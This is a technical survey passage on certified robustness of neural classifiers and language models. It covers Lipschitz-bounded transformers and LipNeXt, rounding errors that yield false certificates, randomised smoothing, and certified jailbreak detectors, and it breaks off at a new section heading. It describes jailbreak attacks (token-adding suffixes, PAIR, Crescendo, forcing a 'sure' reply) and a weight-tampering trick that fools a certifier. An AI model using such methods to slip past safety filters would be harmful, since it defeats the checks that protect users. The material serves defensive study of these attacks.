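In a comparison of 2,400 small networks, Muon gave better predictions and smaller bounds than AdamW. For example, two image classifiers were both about 45% accurate, but the bound was 15.2 for the one trained with Muon and the soft cap, and 7,618.8 for the one trained with AdamW and weight decay. The classifier with the smaller bound also kept more of its accuracy under attack.

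### Accuracy against sensitivity

A tight limit did little harm to a small transformer. The model, which had 2 million parameters and three pairs of attention and fully connected blocks, learned to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works. It reached 60% accuracy with a sensitivity bound below 2. Its loss of 1.29 was lower than the 1.47 of a published baseline, although the researchers caution that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

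The larger transformers have 145 million parameters and 12 such pairs, and predict the next token of internet text. The table gives the share of tokens predicted correctly and the largest activation seen. Newhouse and colleagues adapted *LipsFormer* (2023), an earlier design for images, to text. It also scales down each block's contribution, but it doesn't limit the weights throughout training.

| Model | Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
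|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | None | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer | None | 10^130 | 30.1% | 61 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Spectral soft cap | 8 | 10^110 | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | 10^264 | 39.5% | 160 |

The last model matched the baseline's accuracy only after training on four times as many tokens. The altered design failed to train without a weight limit. Spectral normalisation was approximate in practice and let norms exceed their limits by about 10%.

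For a binary score with a margin of 10, a bound of 10^264 gives a certified radius of

10 / 10^264 = 10^−263.

In 64-bit arithmetic, the next number after 1 is about 2 × 10^−16 larger, so a computer can't represent such a small change to an ordinary embedding. The certificate is valid, but in practice it covers only the original text.

Even the model with a bound of 10 would certify very little. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and K limits only the RMS of the changes in those scores. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, nearly all of the change could fall on the top two scores, and the gap between them could shrink by √(2 × 50,000), or about 316, times the RMS. A margin of 10 would then give a radius of about 0.003, compared with 1 for a single score. Two unrelated embeddings with an RMS of 1 are typically about 1.4 apart, so the certificate would not cover a typical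 word swap. The radius would shrink much less for a classifier with only a few labels.

### Where the looseness comes from

The factor of 10^264 arises because the bounds compound from layer to layer. With weight norms of 16, a fully connected block can enlarge its input by a factor of 16 × 16 / 1.1289, or about 227. The weighted average reduces this growth, but the limit on the activations still increases about tenfold with each block. Eleven such blocks come before the last attention layer, so that layer's bound must allow for activations of more than 10^11. The bound grows with the square of the activation size, and the last attention layer alone contributes a factor of more than 10^25.

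The largest activation in a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, which suggests that the bound is very loose. This doesn't prove a tighter bound, because text outside the batch could produce larger activations.

A proof that activations never exceed 160 would not be enough either. With that limit and every weight norm at 16, the same formulas still give a bound above 10^100, because they multiply the attention layers' worst cases together.

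A more precise treatment of the softmax would probably help little. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the softmax output never changes by more than half as much as the input scores, and reports a ratio of 0.4995 on attention scores from Qwen3, a model with 8 billion parameters. Emadi measured a different kind of softmax sensitivity in models with 774 million parameters. In every layer, it stayed close to its maximum for at least half of the sampled tokens, even as attention became more concentrated during training. A single softmax step in a real model can therefore come close to its worst case. The product rule assumes that the worst cases of all layers occur together, and how far they can do so is an open question.

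Newhouse and colleagues left tighter methods to future work. The linear bounds described earlier are tighter, partly because each covers only inputs close to one text, but they have to be recomputed for every text. They certified radii of 0.004 to 0.009 for ordinary 12-layer transformers.

### Larger models and other designs

Xie, Luo and colleagues (2026) have since applied weight limits to larger language models in *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere*. They fixed the spectral norm of each hidden weight matrix in models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters. The models trained better than with AdamW or plain Muon. In one test a norm of 2 worked best, whereas Newhouse and colleagues needed 16 in the same rescaled units. However, the method was meant to stabilise training, and limits on individual matrices don't by themselves bound the sensitivity of the whole model, which also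 depends on attention, normalisation and residual connections.

*BlockCert* (2025) certifies simplified copies of transformer blocks, but it has to assume that every block of a real transformer has a bound of 1, which nobody can currently prove. *WARP* (2026) avoids most of the multiplication by applying the radius formula only to the last layers of a text classifier. Its guarantee covers small changes to an internal representation but does not identify which changes to the text would produce them. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional image classifiers.

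A different architecture might stop the bound from growing with depth. Some recent language models apply the same block repeatedly and feed the original input back in each time. Pethick (2026), in *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model*, shows that a common version of this design amounts to

new state = ½ × input + ½ × block(old state).

If the block's bound L is at least 1 but less than 2, changing the input and the starting state by up to r changes the state by at most r / (2 − L), however many times the block runs. If L is below 1, the state changes by at most r. With L = 1.5, the change is at most 2r, whereas simply applying the block 24 times would give a bound of 1.5^24 r, or about 17,000r.

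The developer still has to keep L below 2. Pethick derives weight limits for this purpose. They cover a modified form of attention and the kinds of fully connected block and gate that current language models use. The experiments with certified radii used small classifiers on an artificial task with ten classes. At 70% accuracy, the new limits gave radii 1.2 times as large as those from a limit on the spectral norm alone.

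## A billion-parameter image classifier with exact sensitivity limits

LipNeXt, an image classifier with up to 2 billion parameters, has a Lipschitz bound of 1. It is about 14 times the size of the largest transformer that Newhouse and colleagues trained, which needed a bound of 10^264 to match an ordinary model's accuracy. Size alone therefore doesn't prevent deterministic certification. LipNeXt keeps the bound small by replacing attention and convolution with operations that preserve distances. The evidence so far comes only from images.

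### Layers that preserve distance

An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. For example, the matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) turns (3, 4) into (−1.4, 4.8), and both vectors have length 5. Such a matrix also preserves the distance between any two vectors, so its Lipschitz bound is exactly 1. The same is true of any stack of orthogonal matrices, so multiplying the layers' bounds gives the stack's exact bound rather than an overestimate.

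A developer could also get a bound of 1 by preventing layers from stretching the differences between images while still allowing them to shrink those differences, but the layers might then shrink differences that the classifier needs. If each of 32 layers reduced the difference between two images to 90% of its size, only 3.4% would remain. This would also reduce the margin and therefore the certified radius.

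The choice of nonlinear function matters for the same reason. A ReLU erases all differences between negative numbers. LipNeXt instead takes the absolute value of three quarters of a vector's entries and leaves the rest unchanged. A change to the vector keeps its exact size if it flips no signs, but a change that does flip a sign can shrink, since 1 and −1 both become 1.

### Training by rotation

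An ordinary training step adds a small matrix to the weights, and the result is no longer orthogonal. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, allowed non-orthogonal weights in LiResNet, LipNeXt's predecessor, and used a penalty to keep its layers' sensitivity low. Other methods compute an orthogonal matrix from unrestricted parameters, but Brau and colleagues point out that these methods must repeat the computation in every training pass.

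LipNeXt multiplies the weights W by a rotation instead:

new W = W × exp(A), where exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

Here I is the identity matrix, and A is skew-symmetric, meaning that entries mirrored across its diagonal have opposite signs. For any such A, exp(A) is orthogonal. In two dimensions, the only nonzero entries of A are an angle θ and its negative, and exp(A) is the rotation by θ. The method finds A by removing the part of the gradient that would make W stop being orthogonal.

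Computing exp(A) in full is slow for large matrices. But large models train with small steps, so A is small and the first few terms of the power series are enough. LipNeXt stops at A² if the size of A (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is below 0.05. It continues to A³ or A⁴ for larger steps, and computes the full exponential when the size is 1 or more. This adds at most five matrix multiplications to each update.

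The number of series terms kept matters over a long training run. With θ = 0.01, I + A stretches vectors by only 0.005% per step, but 100,000 such steps would multiply their length by about 148. Adding the A²/2 term reduces the total stretch over the same number of steps to about 0.01%.

The method removes the remaining error by resetting all singular values to 1 after every epoch (one pass through the training data), which gives the nearest orthogonal matrix. Without this correction, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

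LipNeXt also stabilises training by regularly moving the weights halfway back to an earlier version. It returns to the earlier weights and applies half of the rotation accumulated since then. A plain average of the two versions would not be orthogonal. For example, the average of no rotation and a half turn is a matrix of zeros.

### Shifts in place of attention

The network divides an image into a grid of patches, represents each patch by a vector, and needs an operation to carry information between patches. Standard attention has no global bound on its sensitivity. A convolution could also carry the information by combining neighbouring patches, but Brau and colleagues know of no way to apply the rotation method directly to its weights.

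LipNeXt uses a shift. One sixteenth of each vector's entries move one patch to the left, and equal shares move right, up and down, while the rest stay where they are. Entries that leave the grid on one side re-enter on the opposite side. The shift only rearranges numbers, so it preserves every distance. A full block computes

σ(M Rᵀ S(R(x + p)) + b),

where S is the shift, R and M are orthogonal matrices, p and b are learned numbers, and σ is the partial absolute value. R mixes the entries of each vector before the shift, and its transpose Rᵀ reverses the mixing afterwards, so the network learns which combinations to move.

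A theorem motivates this choice. A convolution that treats each channel (each entry of the vectors) separately and wraps around at the edges preserves distances only if exactly one of its weights is nonzero and that weight is 1 or −1. Such a convolution just shifts its input, possibly changing the sign.

A row of patches with three weights a, b and c shows why. An input with a single 1 and 0s elsewhere produces the output a, b, c around that position. Two such inputs with their 1s in different positions are perpendicular, and a linear operation that preserves distances must keep them perpendicular. If the 1s are two positions apart, the outputs overlap in one position, so ac = 0. If they are one position apart, ab + bc = 0. These equations leave at most one nonzero weight.

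The argument requires the grid to be about twice as wide as the convolution, a condition missing from the published theorem. Without it, other weights can also preserve all distances, such as −1/3, 2/3 and 2/3 on a ring of three positions. The omission doesn't affect the usual small convolutions on LiResNet's grid of 16 × 16 patches.

Removing the shift lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting every entry gave 67.4%, possibly because the network then lost information about position.

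### Accuracy as the model grows

The table shows results on ImageNet, where distance is the straight-line distance between images with pixel values from 0 to 1. A radius of 1 allows one colour value of one pixel to change from 0 to 1, or all 150,528 values in the image to change by 0.0026 each, which is less than one of the 255 steps of brightness. Each cell gives the share of unaltered images classified correctly, followed by certified accuracy. BRONet is a convolutional network with orthogonal layers.

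| Network | Parameters | Radius 0.14 | Radius 1 | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 or 86 million (sources differ) | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% | 5.3 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% / 37.6% | – | 10.5 |
| BRONet, extra AI-generated images | 86 million | 52.3% / 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% | 8.9 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% | 17.8 |

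LipNeXt's advantage is clear at radius 1. At the smaller radius, BRONet trained on extra images comes within half a percentage point of the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt, with about one twenty-third of the parameters. Limiting sensitivity also still lowers accuracy. ResNet-50, an ordinary network without that limit and with about 25 million parameters, classifies more than 75% of ImageNet correctly.

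The certificates stay useful as networks get deeper, unlike the bounds in earlier sections. On 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, at radius 1 and width 2,048, certified accuracy rose from 22.4% with 8 layers to 26.9% with 64, and was 26.8% with 128. Widening the network helped more, raising certified accuracy with 32 layers from 22.9% at width 1,024 to 30.0% at width 4,096.

The training times are for a machine with eight H100 graphics processors. If LipNeXt needs the 400 epochs that Hu and colleagues used for LiResNet, training the larger model takes about five days. Certification is much quicker. Hu and colleagues certified all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in less than a minute.

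Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, offer a theoretical reason to expect larger models to be more robust. They study a single attention layer without softmax, which sees N solved examples of a linear regression problem and predicts the answer to a new one. An adversary may shift the distribution of problems by a distance ρ. According to their theorem, this raises the average error by at most

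C₁ × ρ × √(d/m) + C₂ × ρ²/√N,

plus a small term that shrinks as N grows. Here d is the number of inputs in each regression problem, m is the width of the attention head, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. As long as the first term dominates, quadrupling m doubles the shift that the model can tolerate.

But the second term doesn't depend on m, so the guaranteed tolerance eventually stops growing, although in the paper's corollary it grows with √m without limit. The factor √(d/m) also comes from an assumption about how sensitivity depends on width. And the theorem is about average error over many problems, so it doesn't certify any individual input. Larger models also don't always do better in practice. Without extra training data, quadrupling LipNeXt's size on CIFAR-10 lowered certified accuracy at the largest radius tested from 45.9% to 43.3%.

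### When the computer rounds

These certificates assume exact arithmetic. On a real computer, rounding can make the outputs for two inputs differ by a fixed amount, no matter how close the inputs are, so no Lipschitz bound holds for the network as it runs. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined whether the usual looseness of the bounds is enough to cover these errors.

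Murray tested a formally proven certifier that computes with exact fractions and found inputs with false certificates. The radii of these certificates were at most about 2 × 10^−6 in 32-bit arithmetic but reached 0.009 in 16-bit arithmetic. A search in 32-bit arithmetic found no false certificates for ordinary test images at the usual radii of 0.14 to 0.3.

An attacker who controls the weights can create false certificates, though. Murray added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and subtracted the effect at the output. In exact arithmetic, the two changes almost cancel. But 32-bit numbers near a million are about 0.06 apart, so the computer loses the finer digits. The classifier's accuracy hardly changed, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found an image within that radius that received a different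 label. The same attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of those issued.

Murray's repair subtracts the possible rounding errors from the margin. It certifies an input x at radius ε only if

margin − K × ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0,

where K bounds the sensitivity of the margin, E₁ bounds the effect of rounding at x, and E₂ bounds it everywhere within the radius. This check rejected every known false certificate. Certified accuracy fell only from 95.4% to 95.2% for the digit classifier, but from 36.0% to 17.0% for the CIFAR-10 classifier. Comparing each run with a more precise 64-bit run recovered part of the loss, raising the second figure to 27.5%. In 16-bit arithmetic, the repaired check certified nothing.

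The error bounds are useful only if the layer width times the relative rounding error is far below 1. LipNeXt's developers trained it in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a relative rounding error of up to 1/256. At width 4,096, the product is 16. Running the finished network in 32-bit arithmetic would reduce the product to about 0.0002, which might make a repaired certificate possible. However, Murray's theory covers absolute values but not LipNeXt's final pooling step, and the tests used much smaller networks. LipNeXt's tight bound also leaves less room for rounding errors.

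### What a language version would need

The following is analysis, except for the experiments mentioned. The first difficulty is that a shift moves the same entries by the same distance regardless of the input. In a sentence, a pronoun may refer to a noun two words back or twenty, so the model has to select the position to read from based on the sentence's content.

If each block's orthogonal matrix depended on the content of the text, changing the text would change both the vectors and the matrix. If the matrix changes by at most L per unit of input and the input's length is at most B, the block's sensitivity is at most 1 + L × B. With L × B = 0.1, the bound for 32 blocks is 1.1^32, or about 21. Keeping the bound small would require the matrix to depend only very weakly on content, which defeats the purpose of choosing it that way.

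Hu and colleagues tried something similar on images. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 56.6% with a form of attention designed to have a Lipschitz bound, and 62.6% when patches were mixed with fixed weights. Neither version matched LiResNet.

Generating text raises another problem, because each prediction may use only earlier tokens. A circular shift would break this rule by carrying information from the end of the text to the beginning. No linear operation on a text of fixed length can mix tokens in only one direction and preserve all distances. The last token can affect only the last output, so that output must preserve all of the token's information, which leaves no room for information from earlier tokens. The same argument then applies to each earlier token in turn.

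The model could shift entries forwards only, fill the gaps with zeros and discard whatever passes the end. The bound would still be 1, because discarding numbers never increases a distance. On CIFAR-10, filling with zeros instead of wrapping around lowered LipNeXt's certified accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. Shifts of one position would move information 32 tokens in 32 blocks, but doubling the shift with each block, starting from 1, would move it 65,535 tokens in 16 blocks. A classifier that reads the whole text at once could keep the circular shift.

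A large vocabulary is likely to make certification harder as well. When Hu and colleagues increased the number of ImageNet classes from 100 to 1,000, an ordinary network lost about 10 percentage points of accuracy, while certified accuracy fell by about 30. A language model may choose among 50,000 tokens, and several are often equally good, so the top choice may have no margin over the others to certify. Hu and colleagues see a related problem in photographs that show several objects, and mention a weaker guarantee that the right class stays among the top few. A specification for text could require the next token to stay within an acceptable set.

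Finally, text perturbations replace words, and the straight-line distance grows with the number of words replaced. If every synonym's embedding in the 20-word film review is within 0.5 of the original word's, replacing all 20 words can move the input by √20 × 0.5, or about 2.24. A classifier with a sensitivity bound of 1 therefore needs a score above 2.24 to certify a positive review and below −2.24 to certify a negative one. If two certified reviews differ only in the words "good" and "bad", their scores differ by more than 4.47, so the embeddings of those two words must be at least that far apart. For a 200-word review, the required distance rises to 14.1, or 28 times the distance allowed for a synonym. Inserting a word is worse, because it shifts every later word by one position and so changes most of the input.

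## Certificates from voting over masked copies of a text

Randomised smoothing makes many randomly altered copies of a text, for example by hiding most of the words, runs a base model on each copy and returns the label with the most votes. If an attacker changes a few words, many of the copies stay the same, which limits how much the vote can shift. The proof uses only the model's answers, so it applies to networks of any depth and to commercial models whose weights are secret.

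The certificates are statistical, because nobody can run the model on every possible masked copy. But they avoid the problem that made the interval and linear bounds fail, which was that those bounds got looser as the network got deeper.

### How far an attacker can shift the vote

Suppose a text has 50 words, and each copy keeps 10 of them at random and replaces the other 40 with a mask symbol. There are about 10 billion possible copies. Let p be the share of them that the model labels "positive". If p is above 0.5, "positive" wins the vote.

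An attacker now replaces two words. Compare each copy of the original with the copy of the altered text that shows the same positions. If both changed words are hidden, the two copies are identical and get the same label. The probability of this is

(40/50) × (39/49) = 0.637,

so a random copy shows at least one changed word with probability 0.363. In the worst case, every one of those copies voted "positive" before the change and none does afterwards. The new share is then p − 0.363, so "positive" is sure to win if p is above 0.863.

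For a text of h words with k visible and d changed, the probability that a copy shows a changed word is

Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The certificate requires p − Δ > 0.5.

| Changed words | Δ | Vote share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.363 | 0.863 |
| 3 | 0.496 | 0.996 |
| 4 | 0.603 | impossible |
| 5 | 0.689 | impossible |

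Hiding more words lets the certificate cover more changes. With only five words visible in each copy, it can cover six changes, but only if the model labels 98.7% of the copies correctly. Even with a single visible word, the certificate can never cover changes to half of the text.

The operator estimates p from a sample and uses the lower end of a confidence interval. If the classifier labels all 500 sampled copies "positive", p is at least 0.994 with 95% confidence. That is enough to certify two changed words but not three. Certifying three would require 733 copies, all labeled "positive".

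### Masking news and film reviews

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) developed this method for text in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* and called it RanMASK. (*RobustMask* (2025) applies the same idea to models that rank documents.) As their base model, they trained RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, on masked texts. They used 1,000 copies to choose a label and 5,000 more to certify it. The table shows the accuracy of the vote on unaltered texts and the median radius, which is the number of changed words that the method certified for at least half of the texts. AG News contains news articles on four topics, and SST-2 is a two-label version of the SST film-review sentences.

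| Words masked | AG News accuracy | AG News median radius | SST-2 accuracy | SST-2 median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 84.3% | 1 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | none |

Many words in a news article reveal its topic, so a few visible ones are often enough to classify it. The sentiment of a sentence may depend on one or two words, and with 90% of the words masked, the model did no better than guessing.

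These radii may be too large, because RanMASK does not use the cautious rule derived above. That rule assumes that all the affected copies had voted for the winning label. If only a share β of them had, the vote can fall by at most β × Δ, but β depends on which words the attacker changes. Zeng and colleagues set β equal to p after finding that the two were almost the same on average when they picked the changed words at random, which an attacker wouldn't do.

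Suppose a model labels every copy that shows the word "love" as positive, along with 56.25% of the other copies. With 10 of 50 words visible, the positive share p is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5625 = 0.65. For one changed word, RanMASK's rule gives 0.65 − 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.52, which is above 0.5, so it certifies the label. But if an attacker replaces "love" with a word that turns every copy showing it negative, the positive share falls to 0.45 and the label flips. The cautious rule requires a share of 0.7, so it would not have certified the label.

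### Swapping in random synonyms

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaces each word with a randomly chosen related word instead of a mask. Every word has a pool of up to 100 related words, and each copy of the text is made by drawing one word from each pool. If the pools for "good" and "great" share 95 of their 100 words, 95% of the draws for "good" could also have come from the pool for "great". Multiplying these overlaps across all the words the attacker may change gives a bound on how far the vote can shift.

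For a 20-word film review in which every word may change, an overlap of 99% per word gives an overlap of 0.99^20 = 0.82 for the whole review. The vote can then shift by at most 0.18, so a share above 0.68 certifies the review against all 6^20 variants. With an overlap of 95% per word, the vote can shift by up to 0.64, so even a unanimous vote can't certify the review.

The pools often overlap perfectly because of how Ye and colleagues build them. They group words linked by chains of synonyms, and each word's pool is the 100 closest words in its group. If a group has fewer than 100 words, all its members have the same pool, so swapping one for another has no effect on the vote.

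With 5,000 copies per review and a 1% chance of error, SAFER certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews for a classifier based on BERT. An ordinary BERT classifier correctly labeled 91% of unaltered reviews and 20.1% of reviews under attack. On a convolutional network, SAFER certified 81.16%, compared with 79.74% for the interval bounds of Jia and colleagues on the same synonym lists. SAFER's certificates therefore improved with the larger model, whereas interval bounds had produced nothing usable for BERT. On Amazon reviews, which have five possible labels, SAFER certified only 24.92%, compared with 14.00% for interval bounds.

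The pool size needs tuning. With the convolutional network on IMDB, pools of 20 words overlapped too little, and certified accuracy was 65.58%. Pools of 1,000 words changed the reviews so much that accuracy on unaltered texts fell from 88% to 67.54% and certified accuracy fell to 65.13%.

### Letting the model repair the copies

Both methods train the base model on altered texts, which is expensive for a large language model and often impossible for outsiders. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced SelfDenoise, which instead has the model repair each masked copy before classifying it. The model fills in the missing words at masking rates below 70%, while at higher rates the method deletes the mask symbols. The proof still holds because the repair uses only the masked copy, and identical copies lead to the same repairs.

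*Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) reports results for Alpaca, an instruction-following language model, with 500 copies of each of 100 test texts. Against an attacker who can change 5% of the words, self-denoised smoothing's certified accuracy was 11.5% higher than RanMASK's on SST-2 and 26.3% higher on AG News. These are probably relative gains, since the paper elsewhere describes a rise from 57.0% to 64.5% as 13.2%. Both methods used RanMASK's certification procedure, so both sets of certificates depend on its unsafe choice of β.

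The best masking rates were 70% for SST-2 and 80% for AG News. SelfDenoise deletes the masks at those rates, so the gains there don't come from restoring words. Alpaca wasn't trained on masked text, and it apparently does better with a short list of words than with a text full of mask symbols. *MaskPure* (2024) compared filling in the masks with using a RanMASK classifier trained on masked text, and found no benefit from filling at equal masking rates. With 60% of the words masked, both had a median radius of two words on AG News, and accuracy was 94.0% with filling and 95.7% without. Repairing masked text seems to make up for a lack of training on such text, but not to improve on that training.

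*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) aims to make repair faster and the radii larger. It first uses a language model to pick out the most important words of a text and drops the rest. It then replaces random words with synonyms from a dictionary, groups the resulting copies by meaning, and counts only the votes of the largest group. With GPT-3.5 and 1,000 copies per text, the average radius was 1.58 words on SST-2 (against 1.38 for SelfDenoise), 3.51 on AG News (against 3.08) and 1.16 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (against 0.92). Wang and colleagues estimate that their method is about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise, mainly because a dictionary is quicker than a language model.

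The published proof doesn't support these radii. It assumes that two texts produce the same copy whenever all the changed words are hidden, but CluCERT replaces each hidden word with one of that word's synonyms, so the copy still depends on the hidden words. The formula for Δ also doesn't account for how discarding the smaller groups changes the vote. Like RanMASK, the method sets its version of β equal to the vote share. The radius also counts changes to the shortened text, but a change to the full text could alter which words the first step keeps.

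### The price of a vote

The number of copies needed depends on the confidence level and on how close the vote is to the threshold. It doesn't depend on the model's depth, width or vocabulary, so the number of parameters affects the total compute only by changing how much each forward pass takes.

For the 7-billion-parameter model and 100-token text used earlier, processing RanMASK's 6,000 copies would take 8.4 × 10^15 operations, or 8.4 seconds on a processor that performs 10^15 per second. The linear bounds would need more than 1,000 times as much computation.

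The vote takes far more computation than ordinary use, though. A service that classifies a million such texts a day needs about 23 minutes of processor time if it runs the model once per text. With 6,000 copies per text, it needs 97 processors running day and night. If it only takes the vote, with 1,000 copies and no certificate, it still needs 16. The copies are independent, so many processors can share the work and answer quickly, but the total processor time stays the same. A model with 70 billion parameters would need ten times as much.

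Filling in masks adds to the running time, because the model has to write a complete new text for every copy, one token at a time. Ji and colleagues name running time as a limitation of their method but report no measurements, and Ye and colleagues report none for SAFER.

### What the certificate leaves open

The guarantee holds only for the vote, so the operator has to run a vote on every text. Even then, a vote among sampled copies can go wrong, because the certificate guarantees only that the winning label keeps more than half of all possible copies after the attack, and its share might be only 51%. With two labels, a vote among 1,000 random copies would then give the wrong answer about 26% of the time. The operator can reduce this risk to less than 0.1% by certifying a text only if p − Δ is above 0.55.

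Heavy masking can also destroy the meaning, as the SST-2 results show. Training and repair help the model use the words that remain, but they can't recover lost information. The masking certificate also allows any replacement word. If a review is positive only because of the word "good", an attacker may replace it with "terrible", and a certificate for one changed word then guarantees that the classifier mislabels the new review. Zeng and colleagues' definitions require the altered text to keep its meaning, but their proof doesn't use this condition. The problem is smaller for news topics, since swapping a few words seldom turns a sports report into business news.

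SAFER avoids most such cases by allowing only listed synonyms, so it can let every word change at once. Its guarantee doesn't cover misspellings or unlisted synonyms. Masking covers both, but only when just a few words change. It doesn't cover inserted or deleted words, because they shift the positions of the other words. Methods that delete words at random instead of masking them can cover insertions and deletions.

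Testing the vote against strong attacks is a poor substitute for a proof, because such tests are misleading for randomised defences, as Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*. Their attack adds at most 20 tokens to a harmful request and uses full knowledge of the defence. It reduced the measured robustness of defences without randomness to nearly 0%, while randomised ones still scored 62% to 88%. Chen and colleagues don't believe the higher figures, since 20 tokens are enough to change what a request means. They conclude that randomness makes harmful inputs harder to find but doesn't remove them.

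### Voting on what a model writes

Voting requires labels, but a language model answers with text, and two good answers rarely match word for word. Chen and colleagues describe three ways around this.

The simplest approach is to certify a detector that labels prompts as harmful or harmless before the language model answers. If each token is masked independently with probability m, a copy hides all d changed tokens with probability m^d, so the share of copies that the detector flags can fall by at most 1 − m^d. Erase-and-check, covered in the next section, also certifies a detector.

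Chen and colleagues also prove that this bound is the best possible if only the model's vote share is known. They treat the copies as items in a knapsack problem, where each copy's weight is its probability under the original prompt and its value is its probability under the altered prompt. The worst possible detector flags copies with a total weight of p while keeping their total value as low as possible. It starts with the copies that show a changed token, because the altered prompt cannot produce them, so their value is zero. Their total weight is 1 − m^d, so the remaining value is p − (1 − m^d). Any rule that guarantees more from the vote share alone, as RanMASK's does, must fail for some model.

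An advantage of a detector is that its operator can choose a low threshold. With 90% masking and a detector that flags every masked copy of a harmful prompt, the guarantee covers up to six changed tokens at a threshold of 0.5 and up to 21 at a threshold of 0.1. The lower threshold also blocks a harmless prompt if the detector flags a tenth of its copies.

In their experiments, Chen and colleagues replaced tokens with random ones instead of masks, which gives a certificate at least as strong for the same vote share. A detector based on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. One based on Llama-3-8B reached 6.41 when the attacker could change only tokens in a padded region attached to the prompt. These certificates guarantee that the detector still flags a harmful request after the attack. They do not cover requests that the detector missed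 before the attack, or the language model's answers.

The second way is to certify that the model's answer doesn't begin with "sure", because many attacks try to force that word. The certificate must show that the probability of "sure" stays below 1 divided by the size of the vocabulary to rule it out as the most likely first token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this means the combined probability of all other first tokens must exceed 0.99998. Masking can't prove this against even one changed token unless m is at least 0.99998, which would hide nearly the whole prompt.

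In the third and most general way, the model answers every copy of the prompt, and a judge labels each answer as safe or unsafe. Ji and colleagues use this to defend Vicuna, a chatbot model with 13 billion parameters. They take ten copies, hold a majority vote on the judge's labels, and return a random answer from the majority. Against PAIR, an attack that uses a second language model to rewrite harmful requests, the defence raised the share of requests that the system recognised and refused from 28% to as much as 68%. This is a test result, not a certificate, because ten unanimous copies would show only that the share of safe answers is at least 74%, before subtracting anything for the attack.

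More copies would not solve the problem. If the operator wants safe answers with probability 0.99 after one changed token, the bound again requires m to exceed 0.99, and a model given only 1% of a prompt can't answer it. Chen and colleagues accept that certifying whole answers remains difficult and suggest adding facts about the network, such as a Lipschitz bound, to the proof. But useful bounds of that kind don't yet exist for large language models.

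### Conversations

An attacker who can write several messages has more chances to succeed. If each turn of a conversation stays safe with probability at least p, whatever came before, then all k turns stay safe with probability at least p^k. With p = 0.95, the guarantee falls to about 0.60 after ten turns.

In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) try to slow this decline with two assumptions about conversations. They sort conversation states into clusters and bound the risk separately for turns that stay in a cluster and turns that move to another. They also assume "safety persistence", meaning that with probability at least r, a turn leaves the conversation safe and preserves a fixed fraction of its distance from the unsafe states. This gives a bound of r^k.

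The second assumption can't help in the way the paper describes. Persistence requires the turn to be safe and to meet a further condition, so r can't exceed p. The estimates for LLaMA-2-7B are 0.79 for r and 0.78 for p, but that difference can only be estimation error. The formula that combines both assumptions likewise can't give a higher value than the clusters alone, but the paper reports 0.36 for the combination and 0.34 for the clusters.

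Other assumptions also limit the result. The attacker may change at most five characters of a reference message in each turn. The clusters come from 500 harmless conversations, so they may not represent what happens under attack. What counts as safe depends on a list of refusal phrases and unsafe keywords. The definitions require the probabilities to hold for every state and every permitted attacker, but the experiments estimate them from 100 samples per cluster.

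The reported bounds are therefore better read as estimates. For GPT-4o they are 0.55 after five turns and 0.32 after ten, and for LLaMA-2-7B they fall from 0.36 after five turns to 0.02 after 20. Under Crescendo, an attack that starts harmlessly and escalates, GPT-4o stayed safe in 78% of five-turn conversations. This is consistent with the 0.55 bound but doesn't confirm it, because a stronger attack might succeed more often. Computing the bounds for one open model took about 2.5 hours on a single A100 GPU.

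Multiplying the per-turn probabilities is still valid, but guaranteeing 90% safety over ten turns then requires each turn to be safe with probability 0.99. The masking certificate can't provide that for even one changed token without hiding nearly all of the prompt.

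## Guarantees from a small model placed beside the large one

Certifying a large model's answers by voting would require hiding nearly the whole prompt. An operator can instead place a small model beside the large one to decide which prompts go in or which answers come out, and prove a guarantee about those decisions. The proof doesn't require analyzing the large model, so the guarantee doesn't weaken as that model gets deeper or wider. Erase-and-check applies this approach to prompts, and domain certification applies it to answers.

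### Erasing tokens until the request reappears

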